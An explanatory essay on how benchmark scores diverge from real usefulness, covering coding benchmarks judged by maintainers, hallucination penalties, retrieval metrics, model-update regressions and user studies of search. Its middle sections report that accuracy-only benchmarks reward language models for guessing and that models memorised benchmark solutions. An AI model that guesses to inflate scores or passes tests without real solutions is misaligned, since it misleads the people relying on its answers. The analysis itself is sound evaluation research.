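| Handling time | 70 minutes | 100 minutes |

The new model is worse for the office whenever opening a document takes longer than correcting one field. But this assumes that clerks know which documents to open, for example because a program checks that the net amount and the tax add up to the gross. If they have to open all 100, the work takes 430 minutes with the old model and 420 with the new one, which also has the better field score. Likewise, a business that can't tell which 20% of the German receipts are wrong saves much less than the 79.6% figure suggests.

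Some current benchmarks already score whole documents. GDP.pdf, from the company Surge AI, tests models on 100 professional PDFs with 1,275 criteria, and credits a task only if the answer meets every criterion. In September 2026 the best result was 33.2%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests AI models. Each document has about 13 criteria, so a model that met each one independently 92% of the time would score about the same. A legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey also gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, a false statement that the source documents do not support, even if the work meets every criterion.

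### Passing the tests and merging the code

Coding benchmarks use automated tests to grade the software that models write. SWE-bench Verified, for several years a standard measure of coding ability, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a model receives a description of the problem and the existing code, then writes a change, or patch. The patch passes if it satisfies tests the model has not seen. Before merging a patch into the shared code, the maintainers of a real project also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions.

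In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study that applied both standards to the same patches. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the 500 problems. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI. They decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes.

Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted received an adjusted rate of 50%. After this correction, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would still not be merged. On average, the models' pass rate on the tests was 24 percentage points higher than their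 adjusted acceptance rate, compared with a gap of 35 points before the correction.

The correction is based on only 47 patches, so the 68% could easily be off by 13 points in either direction, and METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty. Repeating the calculation with 55% and 81% gives gaps of about 16 and 30 points, so a gap remains, but its size is uncertain. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

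Maintainers rejected some patches for style and others because they broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. A rejection does not show whether a programmer would need five minutes to tidy the patch or would have to rewrite it. METR also tried a more lenient standard that counted a patch as successful if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the models again scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests.

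This is mostly another level gap, since newer models generally did better by both standards. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

In the study, Claude Opus 4 produced 60 patches that passed the tests, against 51 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, but METR describes the improvement in merge rate as minimal. Many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. The comparison covers only 95 problems.

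The other comparison uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long they take humans.

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |

The three models rank in opposite orders on the tests and in the maintainers' judgments, which is what we would see in a reversal. But METR strongly caveats these estimates because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and the calculation extrapolates beyond that range. The figures justify looking for a reversal in a larger study, but they are too weak to establish one.

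METR is also cautious about what the study implies for the usefulness of AI, because each model had one attempt and no chance to revise, while a human programmer normally reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025 and is well behind current ones. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks their projects normally run, and they may have recognised some old human patches. METR still suggests that the gap makes the slowdown it found in its 2025 trial of AI-assisted developers slightly less surprising.

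To save time, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check of failures, only one of 27 problems had a valid patch that the tests had rejected, which supported this assumption. OpenAI found many more such errors among hard problems. It audited 138 that one of its models did not solve consistently, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower because OpenAI audited only these harder problems, but the roughly 82 flawed ones are about 16% of the full 500. Tests can therefore reject valid patches as well as accept bad ones.

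OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions from memory. A higher score might then reflect more exposure to the benchmark during training, without the model being any more useful to a programmer with a new problem. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Its human reviewers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

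FrontierCode, a newer benchmark from the company Cognition, grades a patch on whether a maintainer would merge it. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56% on it and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 51%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). These figures can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because the tasks are different and there is no matching score from tests alone.

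### Guessing and abstaining

F1 can reward an entity recogniser for giving no output, but accuracy rewards a question-answering system for guessing. It gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks grade this way, and that developers who train models to do well on them teach the models to guess.

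Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an office asks a model 100 questions. The model knows the answers to 60, and on the other 40 a guess has a one in eight chance of being right. When the model abstains, an employee spends 5 minutes finding the answer. When it gives a wrong answer, the office spends 30 minutes fixing the consequences.

| | Model always guesses | Model abstains when unsure |
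|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 35 | 0 |
| No answer | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 60% |
| Staff time | 1,050 minutes | 200 minutes |

Guessing adds 5 points of accuracy and more than quintuples the work. For this office, a guess with probability p of being right adds an average of 30 × (1 − p) minutes of work, so the model should answer only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%, whereas scoring by accuracy rewards answering at any p above zero.

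A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, then answering raises the expected score only when p, the probability of being right, is above k/(1 + k). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%. The penalty has to be 5 to match the office, where a right answer saves 5 minutes compared with an abstention and a wrong one adds 25.

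Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of this type with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100 and amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis' page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

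The table compares four models on this version in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis published the accuracy and net score for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since replaced with version 5.2, and gave the results for the other models in its October announcement. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published figures and the definitions. The last column uses the invented office's costs and counts partial answers as no answer.

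| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score | Staff time per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22 | 46 | about 710 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 | 48 | about 610 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5 | 54 | about 325 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2 | 46 | about 310 minutes |

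Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, but Carbon had the highest net score. An office that replaced Carbon with Fable 5.1 would gain 10 points of accuracy, but wrong answers would rise from about 5 to about 22 per 100 questions. Under the invented figures for staff time, the staff's work would more than double. Argon, the least accurate of the four, would leave the staff with the least work, although its lead over Carbon is small enough that it could be due to rounding.

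These are real answers from recent models, and the two scores rank the models differently. The loss to the office still depends on how much more harm a wrong answer is assumed to do than no answer. Carbon and Fable 5.1 break even when a wrong answer does about 1.6 times as much harm as no answer. Below that ratio, the more accurate model is the better choice. An office where staff check every answer could well be below it, because they would catch most wrong answers before acting on them. The share of questions that a model knows will also differ between an office and a benchmark designed to be difficult.

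The hallucination rate alone isn't enough to make the choice, because it leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. A model with 90 right answers and 6 wrong ones out of 100 has a rate of 60%. One with 50 right and 20 wrong has a rate of 40%, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Carbon's rate was nearly three times Argon's, but Carbon answered enough additional questions correctly that its net score was 8 points higher.

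The same caution applies to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its hallucination rate was 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis had reported 50% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model had the second-highest accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. If accuracy rose enough between the two versions, the number of wrong answers could have stayed the same or fallen despite the higher rate.

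The comparison also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported almost identical net scores of 43 for GPT-6 Astra and 42 for Gemini 4 Argon on the benchmark's earlier version. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and Argon 50%, but their hallucination rates were 51% and 15%, which works out at about 19 and 8 wrong answers per 100 questions. Astra's additional right and wrong answers nearly cancel out with a penalty of 1, but Argon is far ahead with the office's penalty of 5.

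A model can become more accurate without guessing more. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for the older model, and that its accuracy was modestly higher. The new model must therefore have given fewer wrong answers as well as more right ones, so it scores better than the older model however heavily wrong answers are penalized.

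## Experiments that replace one component or model version

Disagreement between two scores for the same outputs does not show what would happen to a system if its developers trusted one of them. Researchers can test this by replacing one part of the system, then measuring how the new part does on its own test and how the whole system performs. The whole-system measurement, called an extrinsic evaluation, is usually another automatic score, such as the share of questions answered correctly. A drop in that score therefore suggests worse performance in the application but does not measure it directly.

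### When a better part makes the whole system worse

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied systems in which one model's output is another model's input. They define a *self-defeating improvement* as a change that makes the earlier (upstream) model better on its own test but makes a later (downstream) model worse, even after developers retrain the downstream model on the new output. The retraining condition matters because any model can do badly when its input suddenly changes, and retraining often fixes that.

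Developers could try to avoid the problem by training all the models together. Wu and colleagues write that this is often impractical because a cloud provider may control one of the models, the models may use incompatible software, or one upstream model may send its output to hundreds of others that have different requirements.

To find the source of the loss, they compare the downstream model's expected loss with the lowest that any system could achieve, and split the difference into three parts:

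downstream risk = upstream error + downstream approximation error + downstream estimation error

Suppose one model transcribes phone calls and another sorts the transcripts by topic. The developers upgrade the transcription model and retrain the sorting model.

| Error rate in sorting calls | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest that any system could reach | 5% | 5% |
| Lowest that any model could reach from these transcripts | 8% | 6% |
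| Lowest that this type of sorting model could reach from them | 10% | 11% |
| Actual | 14% | 15% |

Each part of the risk is the difference between one row and the next. The upstream error falls from 3 points to 1 because the new transcripts contain more of the information the task needs. The approximation error rises from 2 points to 5 because this type of sorting model can't use the extra information. The estimation error stays at 4, so the total rises by one point.

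Any of the three can increase after an upgrade. Upstream error rises when the new output is less useful for the later task, regardless of which model uses it. One cause is mismatched losses, where the upstream test penalises mistakes that don't matter downstream or fails to penalise ones that do. Another is mismatched data, where the upstream test concentrates on cases that are unimportant downstream. For example, an image model may get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs almost identically, which removes the information a later model needs to distinguish breeds.

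Approximation error rises when the downstream model is too simple to benefit from the upstream model's new output. In a constructed example, the upstream model predicts points on a plane and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. The upstream model's new predictions are closer to the correct positions, but no straight line separates the classes as well as before. Estimation error rises when the downstream model is flexible enough but has too little training data to learn from the new output. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has to learn a curved boundary from six labelled points.

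If a system has two upstream models whose mistakes happen to cancel out, correcting one can remove a pattern that the downstream model was using. If the corrected model now makes the same predictions as the other one, the downstream model loses a second source of information.

Their realistic experiment tested car and pedestrian detection, not language. Two cameras side by side photograph a street, and an upstream model estimates disparity, the horizontal shift of each point between the two images. Software converts disparity into distance, and separate downstream models then detect cars and pedestrians. The old upstream model was trained to minimise distance error, and the new one to minimise disparity error, which was also the test metric. The new model's average disparity error was lower, at 1.21 instead of 1.28, but car detection got worse with both detectors they tried. Average precision,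 a score out of 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 with one and from 33.64 to 32.78 with the other.

The likely cause is a mismatch between the losses. Distance is a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, a one-pixel error misplaces an object 10 metres away (a disparity of 40 pixels) by about 25 centimetres, and an object 50 metres away (8 pixels) by 6 or 7 metres. Both errors count equally in the test metric. The new model was more accurate than the old one within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

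The test for pedestrians included only those within 20 metres, where the new upstream model was better, yet one detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. That detector had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the noisier data on distant ones probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new upstream model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20, which was still no better than the original combination's 34.42. The other detector did improve on its original score, reaching 46.14 compared with 43.02.

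These are reversals in the strict sense, since only the retraining changed. The losses for cars are only about one point, and the scores are reported without margins of error, but the losses appear with both detectors.

### Word errors and understanding

In speech recognition, the usual component score is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system inserts, deletes or replaces, divided by the number of words spoken. Sanders and Le (2004), in *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator*, give the example of a system that transcribes "I want to recognize speech" as "I want to wreck a nice beach". The system makes four errors on five spoken words, a rate of 80%. The metric weights every word equally, although a booking depends much more on the name of the city than on "please".

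Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003), in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, tested whether fewer word errors lead to better understanding. Using 469 spoken questions about air travel, they compared two language models, which a speech recogniser uses to judge which sequences of words are likely. The first, an ordinary trigram model, predicted each word from the two before it. The second used grammar rules for items such as cities and dates, and had learned from sentences labelled with their meaning. The same program then extracted the meaning from both sets of transcripts, which meant identifying the kind of request and filling in "slots" such as the departure city.

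They ran the comparison on a fast commercial recogniser and on a slower one that searched more possibilities.

| | Trigram, fast recogniser | Meaning-based, fast recogniser | Trigram, slower recogniser | Meaning-based, slower recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 8.2% | 12.0% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| Wrong kind of request | 7.9% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Slot errors | 11.6% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 8.8% |
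| Processing time per second of speech | 0.5 seconds | 180 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 1,200 seconds |

With the fast recogniser, the meaning-based model made 46% more word errors, but the system made fewer errors in understanding. The paper reports 17% fewer slot errors, although the rounded rates in its table give a figure closer to 16%.

The transcripts show why. The meaning-based model turned "a flight that flies from Memphis to Tacoma" into "a flight the flights from Memphis to Tacoma". It got two words wrong but kept both cities, and the request is still clear. The trigram model turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines", which lost the name of the airline.

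A developer who chose between these models by word error rate would therefore pick the one that misunderstands more requests. But the other model's advantage in slot errors nearly disappeared with the slower recogniser, and Wang and colleagues suggest that slot errors follow word errors more closely when the word error rate is low. With perfect transcripts, slot errors would have been 5.1%, so better recognition could still reduce them a great deal.

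On the fast recogniser, the meaning-based model would take nine minutes to process a three-second question, so no caller could have used it. Wang and colleagues expected better software and faster computers to solve this. Until then, the trigram model was the only practical choice, despite its lower understanding accuracy. Understanding accuracy is also a proxy, because it doesn't measure how long the caller waits.

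Evidence from telephone calls gives more support to word error rate as a measure of performance. Sanders and Le analysed over 1,700 calls to eight travel-planning systems in 2000 and 2001. Completed bookings fell roughly linearly as the word error rate rose. User satisfaction changed little in the 2001 calls until the rate reached about 35% to 40%. The effect on completion was smaller in 2001 than in 2000, which Sanders and Le attribute to better strategies for recovering from recognition errors. They compared calls rather than replacing a component, so other differences between the calls may contribute to the pattern. For example, a confused caller may speak less clearly and be less likely to finish the booking.

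The two studies are compatible, because word error rate can be a reasonable guide when error rates range from nearly zero to half the words, but a poor one for choosing between two models that get different words wrong. In *Semantic Distance*, Kim, Arora and colleagues proposed measuring how far a transcript's meaning is from that of the correct text, because word error rate counts only literal mistakes.

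### Retrieval scores and answer quality

Many current systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component (the retriever) finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Developers often evaluate the retriever separately. A common score is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). Each relevant passage adds more points the higher it ranks, with 1 point for first place and 0.5 for third. The nDCG is the total divided by the total for the best possible order.

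Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, measured both nDCG and answer quality on 2,724 questions. They kept the keyword search and language model the same and changed only how the system ordered or selected the five passages it found. They scored answers by F1, computed from the words each answer shares with the reference answer.

| | nDCG, one passage | Answer F1, one passage | nDCG, up to five passages | Answer F1, up to five passages |
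|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| Reordered by relevance | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| Pruned | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

When the language model received one passage, reordering by relevance improved both nDCG and answer quality. When it received five, nDCG rose but answer quality stayed the same, because the model received the same five passages either way, only in a different order.

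To prune, the system measures how uncertain the language model is about its answer with and without each passage, then removes passages that don't reduce the uncertainty enough. This lowered nDCG but gave the best answers. Replacing pruning with reordering by relevance would more than double nDCG with five passages, but answer F1 would fall from 0.268 to 0.230. The language model would also have to read about five times as much text, although pruning needs extra calls to the model to measure its uncertainty.

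Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval scores correlate only weakly with answer quality, but much of the mismatch comes from their own pruning method. With one passage, the rank correlation between nDCG and answer F1 is 0.9 across keyword search alone and the four methods that reorder passages by relevance. Adding the two versions of pruning reduces it to about 0.1. Retrieval scores are low throughout, so pruning may have helped mainly by removing bad passages, and a system with better retrieval might gain less from it.

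A bad passage can harm a model's answer even when the model also has a good passage. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answers anyway. A passage about the right subject that suggests a wrong answer is harder to reject than one about an unrelated subject.

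In one example, a small model had to name the film that features the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, the model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. With a less distracting second passage about other Willie Nelson songs, it answered correctly.

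Across seven models, adding a highly distracting passage to the relevant one reduced accuracy by about 6 to 11 points. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when the irrelevant passages were highly distracting than when they were weakly distracting, but both sets get the same score on nDCG and similar standard retrieval metrics.

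Better retrievers can make the problem worse, because the irrelevant passages they mistakenly rank highly are often ones that also mislead the language model. Amiraz and colleagues found that adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, made the irrelevant passages near the top of the list more distracting on average. A reranker also brings more of the relevant passages to the top, so whether it improves the whole system depends on which effect is larger.

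Suppose a language model answers 80% of questions correctly when it has the right passage and a weak distractor, 74% with the right passage and a strong distractor, and 13% without the right passage. These rates are close to those Amiraz and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, though theirs come from two different tests. A new retriever finds the right passage for 75% of questions, up from 70%, but it returns only strong distractors, while the old one returned only weak ones. Accuracy then falls from about 60% to 59%. The new retriever would have to find the right passage for 77% of questions to match the old accuracy. This is an extreme case, because a real upgrade would change only some of the distractors.

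A good passage may also fail to reach the language model, because systems often shorten or drop passages to fit a limit on input length. In *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026), this step removed the answer for 27% of the questions with perfect retrieval. On the same dataset, the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top five results explained 8.5% of the variation in answer F1. Adding a variable for whether the answer appeared in the model's final input raised that to 25.7%.

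Some gains in search accuracy barely affect answer quality. To save time, many systems use an approximate search that may miss some of the passages closest to the question in the retriever's numerical representation. Recall here is the share of those closest passages that the search finds, whether or not they are relevant. *ANN Search* (2026) varied this recall from 0.4 to 1.0 and found that answer quality hardly changed on three standard question sets. A team that slows down its search to raise this recall may therefore get no better answers.

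In other experiments, better retrieval did lead to better answers. *AgentIR* (2026) tested retrievers with research agents, programs that search repeatedly before they answer. With one agent, accuracy was about 34% with keyword search, 49% with a general-purpose retriever and 66% with a retriever that also uses the agent's reasoning. The number of searches fell from about 33 with keyword search to 26 with the retriever that uses the agent's reasoning. *Agentic-R* (2026) also reports better answers and fewer searches, with a retriever trained on both the relevance of passages and the correctness of final answers.

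*Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) compared thirteen retrievers and found that the one with the best retrieval score also led to the best answers, but the rankings by retrieval score and answer quality differed below the top group. *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) found that how closely retrieval measures track answer quality varies between datasets. A large improvement in retrieval is therefore a fairly good sign that answers will improve, but a small one needs checking with the actual language model and input limit.

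### Version updates and negative flips

A small overall gain can result from many improvements and nearly as many new mistakes. In *NoteVQA* (2026), a model answered 252 questions about images with and without search. Adding search corrected 33 wrong answers but made 28 right answers wrong, so the net gain was five answers even though 61 had changed between right and wrong.

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured negative flips in image classification and defined the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of test cases. Other researchers divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives a higher rate for the same update.

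Suppose an old model gets 800 of 1,000 cases right. Its replacement fixes 80 errors and makes 60 new ones, so it gets 820 right. The negative flip rate is 60/1,000, or 6%, over all cases, and 60/800, or 7.5%, over the cases the old model got right. If the old model had got only 300 cases right, the same 60 flips would still be 6% of all cases but 20% of those it got right. Readers need to know the denominator before they compare two studies. The change in accuracy is the share of all cases fixed minus the negative flip rate over all cases, here 8% − 6% = 2 percentage points.

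Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied the measure to language tasks, counting negative flips as a share of all cases. One task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Replacing BERT-base, an early language model, with the larger BERT-large raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of cases were negative flips. On a test set of about 40,000 pairs, that means the replacement fixed roughly 1,270 errors and introduced roughly 1,130 new ones. Even retraining BERT-base from a different random starting point produced negative flips in 2.3% to 4.2% of cases on four tasks, and accuracy did not improve on three of them.

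A more accurate model can also introduce new errors in tasks with more complex outputs. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) studied models that convert requests to a virtual assistant into a structured form. A larger model was 1.3 points more accurate than the old one, but 3.32% of cases were negative flips, where the old model was right and the new one was wrong. These made up about a quarter of the new model's errors.

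Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied more recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the main comparison covered five updates within the same model family. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but every update also produced negative flips. On 164 programming tasks, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. Sheng and Lu divide these failures by the number of tasks the old model solved, which gives a rate of at least 8% for every update.

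One example is a word problem about a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who each pay $15. The old model correctly calculated the weekly earnings as $7,425. The new one answered $2,925, the earnings from only one weekday and Saturday. The models in this study are much weaker than current leading ones and answered without an explicit reasoning phase, so the rates may not apply to newer systems.

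Developers can reduce negative flips, but a low rate alone does not show that the new model is better. Yan and colleagues point out that copying the old model gives a rate of zero and no improvement. Xie and colleagues trained new models to imitate the old one where they would otherwise have introduced an error. For updates to BERT-large, this cut the average negative flip rate over seven tasks from 4.57% to 2.91%, and average accuracy rose slightly.

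Sheng and Lu instead tried sending the 10% of requests with the highest predicted risk back to the old model. This repairs some negative flips but also loses some answers that only the new model gets right. Only one of the three results they highlight was a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three of the 164 programming tasks. They also chose the warning signal for each update after seeing the results, so a team that doesn't have the correct answers might do worse.

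A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. An application with many negative flips can still be better overall. It becomes worse only if the new errors do more harm than the corrected errors did. This can happen when downstream software depends on the old model's output, or when users have learned which cases they can trust the old model with.

Suppose the office that had 1,000 cases checks the model's answers on difficult cases, where correcting an error takes 3 minutes. It accepts the answers on routine cases without checking, and each error there loses the office 30 minutes. If all 80 corrected errors are in difficult cases, the new model saves 240 minutes. If all 60 new errors are in difficult cases too, they take 180 minutes to correct, and the office saves 60 minutes overall. But if 10 of the 60 are in routine cases, the new errors take up 450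 minutes and the office loses 210 minutes overall. Three new errors in routine cases are enough to cause a net loss. Accuracy rises by 2 points and the negative flip rate is 6% whether the office gains or loses time.

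## Controlled experiments with people using the systems

Researchers can replace a component and compute a new score without anyone using the system. But people adapt to their tools. Someone with a poor search engine rewrites the query, and someone with good advice may ignore it. To account for this, researchers give people different versions of a system, usually at random, and record how long they take or what they decide. Such an experiment can end in a level gap, a flat result, a reversal or *agreement*, where the system with the better benchmark score also helps people more.

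### Early experiments with search engines

Search researchers have run experiments like this since the 1990s. Their usual benchmark metric is average precision. To calculate it, an evaluator goes down the ranking, notes the precision at each relevant document, and averages those values over all the relevant documents. If a topic has two relevant documents, in first and fourth place, the values are 1/1 and 2/4, so average precision is 0.75. Mean average precision, or MAP, is the mean of these scores over a set of topics.

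In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) first tried several ranking formulas on 14 old topics. The best one raised average precision by 81% over a standard baseline, from 0.21 to 0.39. Then 12 librarians and 12 graduate students searched newspaper articles on six new topics, three with the baseline and three with the best formula. They had 20 minutes per topic to find as many different answers as they could, such as countries that import Cuban sugar.

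The searchers found 33% of the answers with the baseline and 39% with the better formula, a relative gain of 18.2%. The better formula's advantage in average precision on the six new topics was almost the same, at only 17.6%. The searchers' gain was not statistically significant, and later papers often cite it as evidence that benchmark gains do not reach users. But an experiment with 24 people and six topics was too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

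The whole gain came from one topic, Cuban sugar. On a topic about falling birth rates, the better formula more than quadrupled average precision, from 0.05 to 0.23, but people found no more answers. On two other topics it lowered average precision by 26% and 57%, yet people still found at least as many answers.

Turpin and Hersh followed this with a question-answering task. *The Good and the Bad System*, by Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, reports that 24 people used engines with MAP scores of 0.27 and 0.35 and did not answer significantly more questions with the better one. *User Adaptation*, by Smith and Kantor, notes that people with the weaker engine in the same experiment submitted three times as many queries to do equally well. The result is flat if the application metric is the number of right answers, but the benchmark and the application metric agree if the metric is effort.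 Effort may well matter more to an office that pays its staff by the hour.

Smith and Kantor tested how far people can compensate for a bad search engine. They asked 36 people to find good sources on 12 topics using Google, and secretly degraded the results for two of three groups during the middle four searches. One group saw results starting from about Google's 300th, presented as the top 20. The other saw results starting from varying ranks, mostly also around 300th. A researcher judged whether each source was good without knowing which version of the search engine had produced it.

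People with the degraded engines were as successful as those with the normal one, which Smith and Kantor attribute to changes in how people searched. Those who consistently got low-ranked results did not take significantly longer either. The drop in quality was very large, but with 12 people in each group the experiment could still have missed a moderate loss in performance. Staff who search all day might also give up sooner than the participants, who were competing for a $40 prize for finding the most good sources and the fewest bad ones.

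### Result lists of controlled quality

Real search engines differ in many ways at once, so two teams built result lists with chosen levels of quality. In *When Will Information Retrieval Be “Good Enough”?*, Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005) started from a real engine's output and corrected its mistakes one at a time, in random order, until the list reached a target score. They hired 33 people to find every part of the answer to a question, such as all the US states and territories that hold caucuses instead of primaries, and kept 27 of them in the analysis.

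Their benchmark metric was bpref, the share of irrelevant text that the average piece of relevant text outranks. They calculated it one character at a time, which makes it the AUC of the ranking. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of whether people work better with a system that has a higher AUC.

People did better overall as the system's AUC score rose from 0.50 to 0.98. Their average time per question fell from about 58 minutes to 40, and the share of answers they found rose from 38% to 56%. But the number of answers they found per minute rose only between 0.50 and 0.60 and again above 0.90, so a developer who raised AUC from 0.60 to 0.90 would have seen little change in that rate.

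The levels did not all use the same topics, which weakens the comparison. Every list below 0.80 was for a hard topic, one on which the original engine had performed poorly, and every list above 0.90 was for an easy one. Allan and colleagues saw the same trends within each group of topics, which suggests that the topics alone do not explain them. For the easy topics, where the engine already averaged 0.72, they estimated that accuracy would have to improve by 25% to 40% before people noticed any benefit.

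People also stopped searching too early. Even with almost perfect lists, they believed they had finished when they had found no more than about 60% of the answers, and better ranking can't recover the rest once they have stopped.

In *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, Turpin and Scholer (2006) had thirty people search on 50 topics, using result lists with mean average precision (MAP) scores from 0.55 to 0.95. When participants had to find a single relevant document, the time they took showed no significant relationship with MAP. When they had five minutes to find as many relevant documents as possible, the number they found had a weak positive relationship with MAP.

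A mismatch between metric and task probably explains part of this. Suppose a topic has ten relevant documents. One ranking puts a relevant document first and the other nine in places 11 to 19. A second puts an irrelevant document first and the relevant ones in places 2 to 11. Average precision is 0.44 for the first ranking and 0.80 for the second, yet a person who needs only one document finds it sooner with the first. Consistent with this, Turpin and Scholer found that search time had a weak but significant relationship with a simpler metric, whether the top result was relevant.

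Turpin and Scholer's experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary improvements to a search engine. One reader of Tunkelang's blog post *A Utilitarian View of IR Evaluation* (2008), which had cited the study, called the study "FAR from a definitive nail in the coffin for MAP". One reason for caution is that even the worst lists in the experiment were much better than real ones. They had a MAP of 0.55, while the engines that Hersh and colleagues tested on their old topics scored between 0.21 and 0.39. At 0.55, a relevant document is usually near the top already, so a better list can save little time.

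### A larger study that found agreement

An engine with a higher average score can still be worse on particular topics, as in two of the six topics that Hersh and colleagues used. To address this weakness of earlier experiments, Al-Maskari and colleagues took three engines and, for each of 56 topics, compared only the one with the highest average precision and the one with the lowest. Fifty-six students each searched for eight topics, with seven minutes per topic. They used the better engine for four topics and the worse for the other four, without knowing which was which.

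| | Worse engine | Better engine |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Relevant documents saved | 2.21 | 3.37 |
| Minutes to save the first relevant document | 1.83 | 1.47 |
| Queries per topic | 4.09 | 3.27 |

People with the better engine saved about 50% more relevant documents, found the first one sooner and needed fewer queries. They also reported being more satisfied. All of these differences were significant.

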